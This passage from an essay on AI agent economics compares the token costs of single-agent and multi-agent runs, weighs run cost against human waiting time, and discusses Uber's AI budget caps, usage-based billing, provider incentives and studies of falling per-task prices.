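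The extra calls would have increased the number of tokens read by much more if a single agent's context didn't grow so long. With five calls of background and ten for each part, the three agents would still read 720,000 tokens, but one agent working alone would read 1,260,000. Splitting the job would then save both time and tokens. An orchestrator would use some additional tokens to brief the other agents and read their reports.

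Using several agents can cost much more than using one. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data, and grouped the models by how they worked. Switching from one agent to several multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 for models that investigated thoroughly, 4.0 for those that answered too early and 2.3 for those that stopped early. A single-agent run cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, so doubling the cost would matter far more to a user of Astra.

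### The price of a minute

Whether a faster run is worth the extra money depends on who is waiting. Suppose one run costs $1 and takes 20 minutes, while another costs $4 and takes 5 minutes. If an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour waits for the result, the faster run is cheaper overall. The slower run is cheaper if the engineer does other work and loses only a tenth of the time, or leaves the job running overnight.

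| | Bill | Total if the engineer waits | Total if a tenth of the time is lost | Total overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute run | $1 | $34.33 | $4.33 | $1 |
| 5-minute run | $4 | $12.33 | $4.83 | $4 |

The faster run costs $3 more and saves 15 minutes, so it is worth choosing if waiting costs more than $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. No single time penalty in the reward suits both an overnight run and one that someone is waiting for. A penalty above 20 cents a minute trains the agent to choose the fast run even overnight, and a lower one trains it to choose the slow run even when someone is waiting.

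An agent could serve both if it knew whether anyone was waiting. A developer could tell it with a tag, as CARE-PO does with effort levels, and set the price of time to match during training. The tag would need some detail, because in the middle case, an engineer who can easily switch to other work is close to the break-even point even at $100 an hour.

### Company bills and caps

When an employer pays for the tokens, engineers can choose the fast run and save time without paying the extra $3 themselves. Both benefit if the engineer is waiting for the result. But engineers have little reason to choose the cheaper run for overnight work, or to stop an agent that is wasting tokens.

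Such costs can build up quickly. Uber's chief technology officer said in April 2026 that the company had already used its AI budget for the whole year. Uber had previously encouraged engineers to use AI tools as widely as possible and reportedly ranked them by usage, according to News Ghana's *Uber Caps Staff AI Spending After Budget Overrun*. Ranking engineers by usage gives them credit for wasteful use as well as useful work.

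Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, Bloomberg). The limit applies only to agentic tools such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the limit. Spread over 20 working days, $1,500 pays for 75 of the $1 runs or about 19 of the $4 runs each day.

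A cap gives employees a reason to avoid waste, but someone close to the limit may choose the slower run to save $3 and spend 15 minutes waiting, which costs the company $25. Employees far below the limit still have little reason to economise. A budget for each job, based on how urgent it is, would avoid both problems but take more work to manage.

Uber's chief operating officer said it was very hard to link the company's growing use of AI to more useful features for customers. If the company can't measure what it gains from a finished task, it can't work out how much to spend on one. By August, Uber had cut its AI costs even as usage jumped (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*), so it could save money without asking its staff to use AI less.

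Usage-based billing exposes more customers to these costs. The Chinese business column *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？* (江瀚视野, 2026) reports that GitHub has moved its Copilot coding assistant to token-based billing and that developers objected. Under a flat subscription, a wasteful run takes the user's time and the provider's computing power. Under usage-based billing, the user or their employer also pays for the wasted tokens. This makes economical agents more valuable to customers but weakens one of the provider's reasons to build them.

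### Do providers gain from waste?

A company that sells tokens for more than they cost to produce can earn more when an agent uses more of them. If it charges $3 per million tokens and serving them costs $1, a task that wastes a million tokens adds $2 to its profit, as long as the customer keeps buying and the company has spare computing power.

This incentive mostly disappears when computing power is scarce. Suppose a provider can process 10 billion tokens a day and charges $3 per million. At full capacity, it earns $30,000 a day whether it completes 5,000 tasks at 2 million tokens each or 10,000 tasks at 1 million each. An agent that uses half the tokens lets the provider serve twice as many customers, and the provider could also charge more per token because each token accomplishes more. But if customers wanted only 5,000 tasks a day, that agent would halve the provider's revenue at the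 original price.

Scarcity is the more realistic case at present. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. It estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Developers also pay for the rollouts they use in training, so shorter rollouts save them money before they sell anything.

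Competition also gives providers a reason to economize if customers compare the cost of a finished task. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. But customers can compare token prices much more easily than the number of tokens each model will need, so a provider can advertise a low price per token and still charge more than a competitor for the finished task.

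*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines how charging per token gives a provider a reason to report more tokens than its model produced. The provider can do this because the same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way. The paper gives an algorithm that lets a provider overcharge significantly without raising suspicion, even if it has to disclose how the model generated the text. Charging per character removes this incentive, but it doesn't reward concise agents, because the provider would still earn more from a longer answer. The result isn't evidence that any provider overcharges in this way or trains its models to be wordy.

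Developers' choices give mixed evidence of how much token revenue influences them. MiniMax sells tokens but rewards its agents for finishing sooner, so token revenue isn't its only concern. Kimi made max the default effort level for K3, which increases the number of tokens it sells but also shows the model at its best. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

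If tokens become cheap enough, wasting them may hardly matter. But the price of a token can fall while the cost of a task rises, because agents use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that models used on each benchmark. For models that offered the best combinations of price and performance between April 2024 and November 2025, they estimated how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance fell:

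| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The result for software repair, the only agent benchmark of the three, is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can occur together. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but the best model uses a hundred times as many tokens, running that model costs ten times as much.

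More recent estimates suggest that the price of a fixed level of performance is falling even faster. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall each year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes one example from the report, in which the cost per question of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The calculation assumes that users always switch to the cheapest model that can reach the score, which few do. The five benchmarks used also test mathematics, science and game skills, not long jobs with tools.

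*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers all the models on sale and estimates their capability from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), although it didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The decline came entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The average list price of a token rose by about 7% a year.

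Zhu found no clear fall or rise in the price of a completed task. One version of the index rose by 0.79 a year on a logarithmic scale and another fell by 0.48, but the uncertainty interval for every version included zero. The main difficulty is that the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu has since withdrawn the result for completed tasks that appeared in the first version of the paper.

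As tokens get cheaper, agents may also take on bigger jobs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks often need more steps, and so longer outputs. According to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, the consulting firm Gartner expects the cost of running an agent-based process to rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite gains in efficiency. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that when agents succeeded at longer tasks, they cost no more relative to human work than when they succeeded at shorter ones. This may be partly because agents succeed at only a few long tasks, which are probably the cheaper ones.

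Lower token prices don't make people's time cheaper. If both bills in the earlier example fell tenfold, the slow run would cost 10 cents and the fast one 40 cents. The fast run would then be worth choosing if waiting cost more than $1.20 an hour, instead of $12. For the engineer who loses only a tenth of the waiting time, the totals would be $3.43 for the slow run and $1.23 for the fast one, so the fast run would now be cheaper. An agent trained on the old token prices would still choose the slow one.
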